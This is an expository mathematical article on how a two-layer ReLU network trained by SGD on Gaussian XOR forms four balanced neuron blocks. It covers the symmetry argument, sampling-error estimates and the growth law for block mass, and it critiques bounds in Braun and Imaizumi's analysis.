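# How neurons form four balanced groups when a two-layer network learns Gaussian XOR

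## The Gaussian XOR task and the network that learns it

Gaussian XOR is a small classification problem that theorists use to study how neural networks find out which parts of their input matter. An input is a vector x of d numbers, each an independent draw from the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Its label is

y = −sgn(x1 x2),

which is +1 when the first two coordinates have opposite signs and −1 when the signs agree. The other d − 2 coordinates carry no information. The name is short for "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

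A two-layer neural network can learn this rule by gradient descent from a random start. Its neurons grow at quite different speeds, but they end up in four groups, one for each useful direction, with nearly equal total weight. Braun and Imaizumi (2026) analysed this form of the task in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, building on Glasgow's (2023) study of the simpler case with ±1 inputs, *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They were interested in problems whose classes touch, as the handwritten digits 4 and 9 do in the MNIST image dataset.

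### Why a linear classifier fails and four neurons suffice

Four sample points show the difficulty. The last two columns use the unit vectors μ1 = (1, −1)/√2 and μ2 = (1, 1)/√2 in the plane of the first two coordinates.

| (x1, x2) | label y | μ1·x | μ2·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | +1 | −√2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 | −√2 |

A linear classifier predicts the sign of v·x + b for some vector v and number b. To get the first two points right, it needs v·x + b > 0 at both. These points are opposites, so adding the two inequalities cancels v and leaves 2b > 0. The last two points similarly give 2b < 0, and no b satisfies both. Without the offset b, the classifier is right on exactly half of all inputs, because y is the same at x and −x while v·x changes sign. Minsky and Papert raised this limitation as an objection to single-layer networks.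 Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, call a related Gaussian problem arguably the simplest model that needs more than one layer.

The table also points to the solution. The positive points lie along ±μ1 and the negative ones along ±μ2, and this pattern holds for every input. Squaring and subtracting gives (μ1·x)² − (μ2·x)² = −2 x1 x2, so

y = sgn(|μ1·x| − |μ2·x|).

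An absolute value is easy to build from the ReLU function σ(u) = max(0, u), because |u| = σ(u) + σ(−u). Four ReLU neurons therefore solve the task exactly:

σ(μ1·x) + σ(−μ1·x) − σ(μ2·x) − σ(−μ2·x).

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give this network, up to scale, as the smallest optimal one for ±1 inputs. It is also correct for Gaussian inputs, by the identity above. The four vectors ±μ1 and ±μ2 are the signal directions. The output equals y·√2·min(|x1|, |x2|), which is the correct label times √2 times the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary.

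### The network, the loss and the training rule

The network that has to find this solution has m neurons, usually far more than four. Each neuron consists of a weight vector w in d dimensions and a single output weight a, and the network averages their contributions:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a σ(w·x).

The network's prediction is the sign of f(x). A neuron affects the output only on inputs where w·x > 0, raising it if a is positive and lowering it if a is negative.

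Training reduces the logistic loss, 2 log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is small when f(x) is large in magnitude and has the same sign as the label y. In the gradient, each sample is weighted by g(x) = 2/(1 + exp(y f(x))). The factor 2 makes g equal to 1 when the output is zero, so every sample has the same weight at the start. Later, g falls towards 0 on samples that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and rises towards 2 on those it gets badly wrong.

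The training method is minibatch stochastic gradient descent. Each step draws a batch of V new samples and updates every neuron with step size η:

w ← w + η · (batch average of a·y·g(x)·x over samples with w·x > 0, counting the rest as zero)

a ← a + η · (batch average of y·g(x)·σ(w·x))

Both layers move at once, and the speed of each is proportional to the size of the other. (The gradient here carries an extra factor of m, which cancels the 1/m in the network; as Glasgow notes, a larger step size would do the same job.)

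Training never reuses a sample, so a run of T steps uses V·T samples, and the weights at each step are independent of the next batch. This is an idealisation, since practitioners reuse their data, but the independence helps the proofs show that each step stays close to the gradient over the whole distribution. The obvious way to handle reused data is to require the gradient on the training set to match the true gradient for all possible weights at once, but Glasgow points out that this would take at least order d² samples, and the analysis aims to show that fewer are enough.

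Each w starts at a random point drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius θ, and each a starts at +θ or −θ with equal probability. In Braun and Imaizumi's theorem θ shrinks like a power of 1/log d, and in their main simulation it is 0.01. Every term in the sum then has size around θ², and the random signs of a make the terms nearly cancel. With the simulation's 400 neurons, the initial output on a typical input is a few millionths. The initialization sets |a| = ‖w‖ because, in the limit of very small steps, gradient descent preserves this equality for ReLU neurons, so a cannot change sign unless the neuron shrinks to zero. The initial sign of a therefore effectively determines whether the neuron pushes the output toward the positive or the negative class.

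The random draw leaves each neuron only weakly aligned with the directions that matter for the task. In d dimensions, a random vector of length θ has a component of only about θ/√d along any given direction. For d = 600, that is about 4% of its length, and the rest is irrelevant to the task.

### Three versions of XOR and their margins

Theorists study XOR with several input distributions, and a result for one may not hold for another. The distributions differ mainly in their margin, which is how far every input is guaranteed to be from the decision boundary. For the rule −sgn(x1 x2), the boundary is the set of points where x1 = 0 or x2 = 0, so an input's distance from it is min(|x1|, |x2|).

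In Boolean XOR every coordinate is +1 or −1, so every input lies at distance exactly 1 from the decision boundary, and the pair (x1, x2) takes only the four values in the table. Once the noise is under control, a proof can follow the network's output at those four points and ignore the rest of the plane. Glasgow handles the later part of training this way.

Gaussian XOR has zero margin, meaning that some share of the inputs lies within any given distance of the boundary, however small. About 15% lie within 0.1 and 1.6% within 0.01. Only one input in ten is as far from the boundary as every Boolean input is. A network that is slightly off will misclassify some of the close inputs, so no guarantee can hold for every input. Glasgow expected the early part of the Boolean analysis to extend to Gaussian inputs but knew no direct way to extend the later part, because badly unequal groups could make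 the signal weights grow in the wrong direction. Braun and Imaizumi set out to close this gap.

In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) draw inputs from four Gaussian clouds centred at plus and minus two orthogonal vectors. Opposite clouds share a label, and a fraction of the labels are flipped. The clouds have unit width in every direction, but the theorem requires the squared length of the centres to exceed a multiple of n^0.51·√d, where n is the number of samples. The centres therefore move apart as the dimension d grows, and almost no input falls near the boundary. There is still no strict margin, because Gaussian clouds have infinite tails, but in practice the margin is large.

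With the centres at a fixed distance, the clouds overlap. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) studies this case, where even a classifier that knows all four centres makes mistakes, because the same x can come from either class. In Gaussian XOR, the label is a fixed function of x and the four-neuron network makes no mistakes. Gaussian XOR is hard because the two classes touch.

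### Learned features against fixed ones

XOR attracts this much attention mainly because it separates two ways a network can learn. In one, the hidden weights w stay close to their random starting values, and training only learns how to combine the features they provide. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of this kind. The random features model freezes every w and fits only the output weights. The neural tangent model replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights. As the width grows, both become kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum Σ β_i K(x_i, x) over the training inputs x_i, where the similarity function K is fixed before training.

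In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden weights move far from their initial values and turn towards useful directions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains how the relationship between initialisation scale, learning rate and width determines which of the two happens. The XOR network described above does feature learning because its initial weights are so small that they must grow many times over before the output is more than negligible.

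Fixed features increase the number of samples needed to learn XOR. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that a kernel method with a rotation-invariant K, meaning one that treats all directions alike, does no better than the best linear fit when it has appreciably fewer than d² samples. For XOR the best linear fit is useless. The label first correlates with the inputs at second order, where the average of y·x1·x2 is −2/π, or about −0.64. There are roughly d²/2 products of two coordinates, and a rotation-invariant kernel has to distinguish the one that matters from all the others. The theorem is for squared loss and inputs on a sphere, but a Gaussian vector in high dimension has nearly constant length, so the difference in inputs is slight.

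For classification, *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compares the neural tangent kernel with a regularised network on Boolean XOR data turned by 45 degrees. The two informative coordinates are (±1, 0) for one class and (0, ±1) for the other, and the remaining coordinates are random signs. With up to d² samples, any predictor built from the kernel keeps a constant error rate. The best network with at least four hidden neurons under a weak penalty on weight size has error of order √(d/n) with n samples, so a multiple of d samples is enough. Wei, Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the kernel spreading its weight over infinitely many random features, so that it cannot concentrate on the four informative ones without an enormous norm. The network result concerns the global optimum of the penalised loss and leaves open whether ordinary training of a network of realistic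 width reaches it.

Refinetti and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary training. They derived equations for stochastic gradient descent on a network with only a few hidden neurons and found near-optimal accuracy on overlapping XOR clouds with order d samples, where kernels need order d² to beat guessing. The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from physics, which they say could be made rigorous. For standard training of both layers, Glasgow proved that d times a power of log d samples are enough for Boolean XOR, and Braun and Imaizumi proved the same for Gaussian XOR. The exponent of the logarithm is large and unspecified, so these results show that the network needs fewer samples than kernels when d is large enough, but not whether it does at d = 600.

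Order d is also close to the least that this kind of training could need, because the training is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating all the data leaves the predictions unchanged. It therefore cannot exploit the fact that the labels depend on only two coordinate axes. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains that the invariance arises because the gradient for w is always a multiple of the input x, with a multiplier that depends on x only through products w·x. The invariance also relies on a starting distribution with no preferred direction.

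Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give a simple example of how rotation invariance can hurt a learning method. Suppose each input has d entries, only one of which is nonzero. That entry is +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. After d/2 samples, at least half the positions have never held the nonzero entry. A new input with its nonzero entry in one of those positions is perpendicular to every training input, so a rotation-invariant method can only guess its label.

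Glasgow proves the corresponding lower bound for Boolean XOR. Test points that have the same inner products with the n training points must receive the same prediction. When n ≤ d/log²d, there are so few possible combinations of inner products that nearly all of the 2^d inputs fall into very large sets that share a prediction. Within such a set, the labels are mixed for at least a quarter of the choices of the two relevant coordinates. The error, averaged over those choices, is at least 3%.

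*Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models* (Troiani, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for Gaussian inputs and a broad class of first-order methods that includes gradient descent. When these methods cannot find any of the relevant directions immediately, they need a number of samples proportional to d to locate these directions better than chance.

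### Unequal neurons, a nearly symmetric network

A network that reaches this sample count has found the four signal directions, but nothing so far explains why it should weight them equally. Equal weights matter for accuracy on Gaussian XOR. If the groups along ±μ1 carry twice the weight of those along ±μ2, the decision boundary lies where 2|μ1·x| = |μ2·x|. Each of its four arms is then about 18 degrees out of place, and the network misclassifies one input in five. Even with a 10% excess, it misclassifies 3% of inputs. On Boolean XOR, neither imbalance would cause any errors, because only the neurons of one direction are active at each of the four points.

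In Braun and Imaizumi's simulations, the totals of the four groups rise almost together throughout training, though the starting point gives little reason to expect this. Some neurons begin with a decent component along a useful direction and others with almost none. Braun and Imaizumi stress that with Gaussian inputs the neurons also grow at different rates, and their bounds allow the signal in one successful neuron to exceed that in another by a factor of order log d. The loss has no term that compares one group with another.

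## Neuron blocks and why they start out balanced

The random initial values of a neuron's output weight a and weight vector w determine which signal direction it follows. If a is positive, the neuron grows towards μ1 when w·μ1 is positive and towards −μ1 when w·μ1 is negative. If a is negative, it grows towards μ2 or −μ2, depending on the sign of w·μ2. Braun and Imaizumi use this to sort the neurons into four blocks before the first training step, and no neuron changes block afterwards. The μ1 block, for example, contains every neuron that starts with a > 0 and w·μ1 > 0.

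The mass of a block measures how strongly its neurons push the output. Write s for the length of a neuron's signal component, which is the part of w along ±μ1 if a is positive and along ±μ2 if a is negative. A block of n neurons has mass

M = (1/n) Σ |a| s,

where the sum runs over the neurons in the block. The unbalance level U is the largest value of |M/M′ − 1| over all pairs of blocks. It is zero when the four masses agree, and U = 0.1 means that the heaviest block is 10% heavier than the lightest.

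### Why the block is the right unit

Once the signal component dominates a neuron in the μ1 block, the neuron adds almost exactly

a σ(w·x) ≈ a s σ(μ1·x)

to the sum that makes up the output. Every neuron in the block then contributes the same function of x and differs from its neighbours only in the factor a·s. The network's prediction depends on the total of these factors. It makes no difference whether one large neuron supplies that total or a hundred small ones do.

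The individual factors vary a lot. At the start, s is the absolute value of a nearly Gaussian number with standard deviation θ/√d, where θ is the initial length of w. The neurons with s above θ/√d make up 32% of a block but 61% of its mass.

While s is much smaller than the length of w, every signal component grows by about the same percentage per step, so these proportions barely change. The growth rate changes once s becomes comparable with the rest of w, which happens sooner for neurons that start with a larger s. We can calculate this effect for very small steps using the linearised loss (the loss expanded to first order around zero output), under which neurons do not influence one another. The product |a|s at first grows at a rate of 0.254 per unit of training time (steps times step size), and the rate later settles at 0.330 as a grows too. A neuron's eventual contribution therefore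 scales as its starting s to the power 0.330/0.254, or about 1.3, so a neuron that starts with s ten times larger ends up contributing about twenty times more.

Braun and Imaizumi do not track this curve. For the stage where speeds diverge, they prove only that the growth rate lies between two constants, and they note that the gap between these bounds complicates the analysis. A proof that followed neurons one at a time could not rule out that one block grows near the upper rate and another near the lower. The block argument works without knowing the growth rate, as long as whatever happens to the neurons in one block also happens, in the same proportions, to the neurons in the other three.

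For Boolean inputs, Glasgow shows only that early in training, for each of the four directions, at least a tenth of all neurons have a strong signal component along it. The masses may differ, because later training raises the weakest direction fastest. No such result was available for Gaussian inputs, so Braun and Imaizumi establish balance early, before the neurons start to interact strongly.

### A quarter turn carries each block onto the next

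The balance argument starts from an idealised network with infinitely many neurons, each following the exact average gradient of the linearised loss. Let R rotate the first two coordinates by 90 degrees and leave the others unchanged, so that (x1, x2) becomes (−x2, x1). R sends μ1 to μ2, μ2 to −μ1, −μ1 to −μ2, and −μ2 to μ1.

The turn flips every label because it changes the sign of x1 x2. It leaves the input distribution unchanged because a standard Gaussian is rotationally symmetric. At initialization, w is uniform on a sphere and a is positive or negative with equal probability, so the neurons (a, w) and (−a, Rw) are equally likely.

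Now compare how these two neurons move. Under the linearised loss, every sample has weight 1, and the force on w is

F(a, w) = a · E[ y(x) x 1{w·x > 0} ],

where 1{w·x > 0} equals 1 on inputs that activate the neuron and 0 elsewhere. For the turned neuron, substitute x = Rx′, which is legitimate because x and x′ have the same distribution:

F(−a, Rw) = −a · E[ y(Rx′) Rx′ 1{w·x′ > 0} ] = a · R E[ y(x′) x′ 1{w·x′ > 0} ] = R F(a, w).

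The sign flip in a cancels the sign flip in the label, so the force on the turned neuron is the original force, turned by the same quarter turn. By the same substitution, the force on its output weight is the negative of the original. The two neurons are therefore still related by a quarter turn and a sign flip after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step, so they always have the same |a| and the same s.

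The map from (a, w) to (−a, Rw) cycles the blocks in the order μ1, μ2, −μ1, −μ2, and back to μ1. Each neuron trajectory in one block occurs equally often in the next, with w rotated by R and the sign of a flipped. The four blocks therefore have equal mass at all times, even if neurons within a block grow at different rates.

The equality holds even if the neurons are not independent. If the population of neurons is symmetric under this map, the output satisfies f(Rx) = −f(x), so an input and its quarter turn get the same weight in the gradient even under the full logistic loss. *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (Hajjar and Chizat, 2022) proves a result of this kind for infinitely wide networks, and *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024) treats general symmetry groups. Independence is useful only when the number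 of neurons is finite.

If the inputs lose the quarter-turn symmetry, the substitution x = Rx′ fails because x and Rx no longer have the same distribution, even though the random start is still symmetric and a quarter turn still flips the labels. In one extra experiment, Braun and Imaizumi give the inputs variance 5 along μ1 and 1 along μ2. About 73% of the labels are then +1, so the learning problem differs between the μ1 and μ2 blocks from the first step. A half turn, which sends x to −x, still preserves the input distribution and the labels. The argument therefore still shows that the μ1 block equals the −μ1 block and the μ2 block equals the −μ2 block, but it no longer shows that the two pairs are equal to each other.

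The proof invokes the Gaussian's full rotational symmetry, but it only requires the input distribution to be unchanged by a quarter turn in the first two coordinates. Inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d meet this condition even though they are far from rotation-invariant. So do Boolean inputs, and XOR cluster data whose four centres are equally far from the origin. Braun and Imaizumi report that training also succeeds with uniform inputs.

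### The sampling error of a finite network

A real network draws a finite number m of neurons, and the draw is never perfectly even. The error at the start is easy to calculate. Measured in units of θ²/√d, a neuron contributes to the total for the μ1 block

X = 1{a > 0} · max(0, G),

where G is nearly standard Gaussian. Half of all neurons have a > 0, so the mean of X is 1/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2, and the mean of X² is 1/4. The variance divided by the squared mean is therefore

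(1/4) / (1/(8π)) − 1 = 2π − 1 ≈ 5.28.

The sum over m independent neurons has a relative standard deviation of √((2π − 1)/m). Braun and Imaizumi's main simulation uses 400 neurons, so each block's total initial mass typically differs from its expected value by √(5.28/400), or about 11%.

The error has two sources. A block may contain more or fewer than m/4 neurons, which contributes 3/m to the relative variance. Its neurons may also start with larger or smaller signal components than usual, which contributes (2π − 4)/m.

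| Neurons m | Error in the number of neurons in a block | Error in their average contribution | Error in the block's total | Inputs misclassified if the imbalance lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 9% |
| 400 | 8.7% | 7.6% | 11% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

The last column gives the misclassified share if every neuron ends up perfectly aligned and the blocks keep their initial proportions. Each of the four arms of the decision boundary lies between two neighbouring blocks and rotates by half the logarithm of the ratio of their totals, in radians. Averaged over the random draw, this share is about 0.9/√m. An error this large would be easy to see, so it matters what later training does to the imbalance. The first row is relevant because Braun and Imaizumi used 100 neurons in their supplementary experiments.

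Early training does not remove the error, because the ratios between blocks stay fixed while all signal components grow by the same percentage. The uneven growth that follows increases the error slightly, because it gives the few largest neurons a greater share of each block. With the power of 1.3 calculated above, the relative error of the totals for 400 neurons rises from 11% to about 13%.

The error comes entirely from the random draw, so a symmetric initialization would avoid it. For example, a network of 400 neurons could start with 100 random neurons and add the three others obtained from each by repeatedly applying the map (a, w) → (−a, Rw). Each set of four has one neuron in every block, so the block totals are exactly equal. They would stay equal under the exact gradient, even with interactions between neurons, because f(Rx) = −f(x) would then hold at any width.

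Braun and Imaizumi keep the ordinary random draw and bound the error throughout the early phase. Neurons that start independently and each follow the linearised loss remain independent, so at any given time a block's mass is an average of independent quantities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such averages, then limits how far the mass can stray from its expected value. Braun and Imaizumi apply it using only the fact that no contribution exceeds 1. But a typical contribution at the start is of order θ²/√d, or about three millionths in the main simulation, so the absolute error must be extremely small to be small relative to the mass. Their proof therefore needs a width somewhat larger than d. This is compatible with the theorem's assumption that the width is polynomial in d, but it does not cover 400 neurons in 600 dimensions. The requirement seems to result from this crude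 bound. Their own estimate of the initial unbalance is of order 1/√m, with no dependence on d, and a bound that used the actual spread of contributions should need a width of only some power of log d.

#### Averages and totals

M is divided by the number of neurons in the block, so U does not measure differences in block size, although they affect the output. A block with n of the m neurons contributes (n/m)·M to the output. Suppose the μ1 block has 110 neurons and the μ2 block has 90, with the same average contribution. Then U is zero for this pair, but the decision boundary between them is almost 6 degrees out of place.

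Defining U through averages does not fit well with the rest of the proof. Braun and Imaizumi calculate the initial balance from block totals, without dividing by block size. Later they compare the network with an ideal one whose four blocks are perfectly aligned and equal, and they bound the difference between the two outputs by a multiple of U. This bound fails in the example above, where U is zero but the outputs differ. (The paper also gives each direction of the ideal network weight M, which should be M/4 if M is an average within a block of m/4 neurons, but this factor of 4 is harmless.) Glasgow avoids the problem by averaging each direction's contribution over the whole network, which accounts for block size.

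This hardly matters for the theorem, because the relative error in block size is √(3/m), which vanishes faster than any power of 1/log d when m is polynomial in d. One can replace averages with totals throughout, and the symmetry argument still holds because the quarter turn also makes the four blocks equally likely. It matters more for the simulation, because differences in block size account for 57% of the variance of the initial totals at any width. If Braun and Imaizumi plotted the masses as they define them, the curves for their 400-neuron run leave out the larger part of the sampling error.

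### Drift from minibatches and interaction

Real neurons also differ from the independent ones in the symmetry argument, because they all learn from the same finite batch and the weight of each sample depends on the output of the whole network. To handle this, Braun and Imaizumi pair every real neuron with an imaginary twin that starts at the same point and follows the exact average gradient of the linearised loss. The sampling calculation applies to the twins. They must then show that the real neurons, averaged over a block, stay close to their twins.

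The batch has to be large because the signal is weak early in training, when the force along a typical neuron's signal direction is only about |a|/(4√d). Estimating this force from V samples gives an error of about 0.7|a|/√V, so V must be well above d for the force to stand out from the error in a single step. The theorem requires at least d/θ samples. In the main simulation, with d = 600 and batches of 82,000, the error in one step is about a quarter of the typical force.

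But errors from successive steps partly cancel. With the simulation's step size of 0.01, their combined effect over the early stage is like changing a neuron's starting signal component by less than 1% of its typical size. A wider network would not average the error away, because all neurons train on the same batch and share part of it. This shared part pushes the μ1 and −μ1 blocks in opposite directions, making one heavier and the other lighter. Larger batches reduce the error, so the final bound on U improves with batch size.

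Neurons interact through the sample weight g(x), which moves away from 1 by about half the output as the network grows. A general bound limits the resulting change in the force on w to 2|a| times the network's average of |a|‖w‖, or roughly 2|a|θ² at the start. This bound is too weak for large d, where it exceeds the signal force of |a|/(4√d) because the radius θ shrinks only like a power of 1/log d.

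Braun and Imaizumi therefore adapt a sharper estimate from Glasgow that applies to one coordinate at a time. They pair inputs that differ only in the sign of that coordinate. If both inputs activate the neuron, their effects on the force cancel except for the small difference in g between them. If neither does, they have no effect. The remaining contribution comes from pairs in which exactly one input activates the neuron. Such pairs are rare when the neuron has a small component along that coordinate, so the error is small when the signal is small.

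The proof must then keep these small errors from compounding, and how hard this is depends on how long the two stages of early training last. In the first stage, the signal components are still small compared with the rest of w. This stage lasts on the order of (log d)/η steps, where η is the step size, which is long enough to multiply the signal by roughly √d. If the growth rate of the gap between neurons and their twins exceeded that of the mass by any fixed amount, the ratio of gap to mass would rise like a power of d, and no batch of size d times a power of log d could make up for that. Braun and Imaizumi avoid this by using the fact that gap and mass grow at the same rate of 0.254 in this stage.

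The second stage, where neurons grow at different speeds, is much shorter, of order (log log d)/η steps, so a mismatch in the rates loosens the bound on U by only a power of log d. A smaller θ and a larger batch can offset this. With high probability, U therefore stays below (log d)^(−c) throughout the early phase, where c can be as large as desired if the batch is large enough. The bound is asymptotic. At d = 600, log d is only 6.4, and the proof does not establish how large d must be for the bound to be informative.

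The printed calculation for the first stage does not quite support this conclusion. It contains an error term, caused by possible differences between |a| and ‖w‖, that does not shrink with the signal component. The block mass is only of order θ²/√d at the start, so dividing the term by the mass gives a large number, whereas the proof has a small one. The term arises because the derivation replaces the ratio s/‖w‖ with its largest possible value, 1, when it is about 1/√d. Keeping the true ratio, and measuring the gaps in s and in a relative to their own sizes, appears to repair the step but adds some powers of log d. This part of the balance argument is less secure than the symmetry, which is exact. In the 400-neuron simulation, though, batch noise shifts the blocks by less than 1% in the early stage, compared with 11% from the random draw.

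## The four-block model of later training

Early training must end because the blocks grow exponentially under the linearised loss, and the output grows with them. Once the output is no longer small, the sample weights g(x) differ noticeably from 1, and the force on each neuron depends on all the other neurons.

For later training, Braun and Imaizumi stop following individual neurons. They track a single number N, the contribution of each block to the output, and derive a growth law for it. This description works only if nearly all the weight lies in neurons that point along a signal direction and the four blocks contribute almost equally. Early training establishes both properties, so they must show that later training preserves them.

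### Signal-heavy networks

As before, s is the length of a neuron's signal component. The rest of the neuron consists of an opposing component, along the other direction of the plane, and a noise component outside the plane. A neuron is heavy if these two components together have length at most ζs, where the tolerance ζ is a power of 1/log d.

In Braun and Imaizumi's definition, a network is signal-heavy if the neurons that are not heavy hold almost none of the weight and the weights of the two layers nearly match in size. The first condition requires the squared lengths of the neurons that are not heavy, summed and divided by m, to be at most ζN. The second requires that no output weight |a| exceed the length of its w, and that the average of ‖w‖² be at most a small amount above the average of a².

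At the end of early training, the noise and opposing components still have a root-mean-square length of at most 2θ, where θ is the initial length of w. About a third of the neurons began with a signal component above θ/√d, and their signal components are now longer than θ by a factor that is a power of log d. N is still small, so most of the output's growth comes later.

The condition persists partly because a heavy neuron's noise and opposing components stay about the same length while its signal grows. A heavy neuron in the μ1 block is active on nearly every input with μ1·x > 0 and on hardly any other. If we reverse the sign of all the irrelevant coordinates of such an input, its label stays the same and its weight in the gradient barely changes. The two inputs push the noise component in opposite directions, so their effects nearly cancel. The pushes on the opposing component nearly cancel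 in the same way when we reverse the sign of μ2·x. The cancellation can fail for inputs close to the line μ1·x = 0, where the small components decide whether the neuron is active, but there are few of these.

For Boolean inputs, Glasgow proves the stronger result that a weighted sum of the squares of the two unwanted components shrinks. Training reduces the noise component if it often outweighs the opposing component in determining whether the neuron is active, and otherwise reduces the opposing component.

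The neurons that are not heavy cannot catch up with the heavy ones, because no neuron grows by a larger percentage per step than a perfectly aligned one. The force on an output weight is the average of y·g(x)·σ(w·x). With the sample weights of a balanced network, this average is at most ‖w‖ times its value for a unit vector along a signal direction. The printed proof of this bound has a sign error in one of its two cases, but the bound is correct. It can be proved by pairing each input with the one that has μ1·x and μ2·x exchanged, which has the opposite label and the same weight. Averaged over the signs of all the components, the neuron's responses to the two inputs differ by at most s/2 times the difference between |μ1·x| and |μ2·x|. A perfectly aligned neuron attains this bound.

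The argument depends on training both layers. Glasgow points out that if the output weights were fixed at size 1, the signal components would grow by a constant amount per step instead of a constant percentage, and light neurons might grow by the same amount as heavy ones. If a heavy neuron of length 1 and a light one of length 0.01 each gained 0.001 per step, their lengths after 10,000 steps would be 11 and about 10. When both layers train, a longer w makes the output weight a grow faster, and a larger a makes w grow faster. Growth is then proportional to size, so the heavy neuron stays at least about 100 times longer.

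The tolerance ζ gets slightly worse over time, growing by a factor of at most 1 + O(ηζ) per step in Braun and Imaizumi's analysis. Later training lasts on the order of (log log d)⁴/η steps, so the total change is negligible when ζ is a power of 1/log d.

### From the real network to the ideal one

Two simplifications turn a signal-heavy network into one that can be described by a single number. Each input consists of z, its part in the plane of the first two coordinates, and ξ, its irrelevant part.

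The first simplification replaces the sample weight g(x) with g(z), the weight the input would have if its irrelevant coordinates were zero. Glasgow made the same replacement for Boolean inputs and called the result the clean gradient. Whether a neuron is active still depends on all of x. The outputs at x and z differ only through the noise components of the neurons, so the error in the force on w is at most |a| times the network's average of the product of |a| and noise length. This bound is of order |a|ζN in a signal-heavy network.

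The second simplification replaces the network's output at z by that of the ideal network,

f(z) = N(|μ1·z| − |μ2·z|),

which has four perfectly aligned blocks of equal mass. Here N is a block's total contribution to the output, the sum of |a|s over its neurons divided by m. A block of m/4 neurons whose average product |a|s is M therefore has N = M/4. If U is the unbalance level, the largest relative difference between block masses, this replacement changes the force on w by at most 4|a|NU.

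Both errors must be small compared with |a|g, the force that drives the signal, where g is the average margin defined below. They are small when d is enormous, because ζ and U are then powers of 1/log d while N only reaches order log log d. The second bound is useless for a network of practical size. At N = 10, g is about 0.004, so 4NU is below g only if U is below 0.0001, but the random draw alone leaves the blocks of a 400-neuron network with a typical error of about 13% at the end of early training. The ideal network therefore describes such a network only if later training removes the imbalance.

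### The average margin and the growth law

The average margin is

g = E[ g(z) · y · σ(μ1·z) ],

written without an argument to distinguish it from the sample weight g(z). It is the average force along μ1 on a neuron of the μ1 block whose output weight is 1. The ideal network has the quarter-turn symmetry of the task, so the other three blocks have the same average margin.

In one step, a heavy neuron's signal component s increases by η|a|g and its output weight |a| increases by ηsg. Because |a| and s are nearly equal, their product grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηg, up to a term of order η². Every heavy neuron has the same factor, whatever its size, so the whole block grows by it too:

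N(t+1) = (1 + 2ηg) N(t).

The differences in growth rate that complicated the end of early training are gone because all the neurons that matter now point in the same directions.

Braun and Imaizumi bound g from above and below but do not evaluate it. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, does so. Let X1 = μ1·x and X2 = μ2·x, which are independent standard normal variables, and let

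D = ||X1| − |X2||.

D is √2 times the distance from the input to the nearest decision boundary, and the ideal network has y f(z) = ND. Two symmetries simplify g. Reversing the sign of X1 changes neither the label nor the sample weight, so we can replace σ(X1) by |X1|/2. Exchanging X1 and X2 flips the label and keeps the sample weight, so we can then replace y|X1| by D/2. This gives g = ¼E[g(z)D], or

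g = ½ E[ D / (1 + e^(ND)) ].

So g is an average of the inputs' margins D, with most of the weight on inputs the network does not yet classify confidently.

At N = 0 the formula gives g = E[D]/4. The mean of D is (4 − 2√2)/√π, or about 0.661, so g is about 0.165. N grows at a rate of 2g ≈ 0.330 per unit of training time, the same rate as aligned neurons at the end of early training.

For large N, only inputs with D of order 1/N still have any weight. The probability density of D at zero is 2/√π, and the substitution u = ND gives

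g ≈ (1/(√π N²)) ∫ u/(1 + e^u) du = π^(3/2)/(12N²) ≈ 0.46/N²,

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity and equals π²/12. In continuous time the growth law becomes dN/dt = 2gN ≈ 0.93/N. Its solution is N² ≈ 1.86t, so N grows like the square root of training time.

The same substitution gives the ideal network's loss, 2E[log(1 + e^(−ND))], which is about π^(3/2)/(3N), or 1.86/N, for large N. The loss therefore falls like 1.36/√t.

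| N | Average margin g | Growth rate of N per unit of training time | Loss of the ideal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.165 | 33% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.088 | 18% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.0040 | 0.80% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.000046 | 0.009% | 0.018 |

At the step size of 0.01 used in Braun and Imaizumi's main simulation, N takes about 7,300 steps to grow from 1 to 10 and roughly 550,000 more to reach 100.

In Boolean XOR, every input has the same margin, so all the sample weights shrink exponentially as the blocks grow, and N increases only logarithmically with training time. The blocks grow much faster in Gaussian XOR because there are always inputs near the boundary that drive their growth. The network cannot yet classify those inputs with confidence, so the loss falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√t compared with 1/t for Boolean XOR.

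### The bounds in the paper

Braun and Imaizumi state that, for large N, g lies between two constant multiples of 1/N³. Their lower bound is consistent with g ≈ 0.46/N², but their upper bound is not, because 0.46/N² eventually exceeds any constant multiple of 1/N³. The product N³g is 0.088 at N = 1, 4.0 at N = 10 and 46 at N = 100, and it keeps growing in proportion to N.

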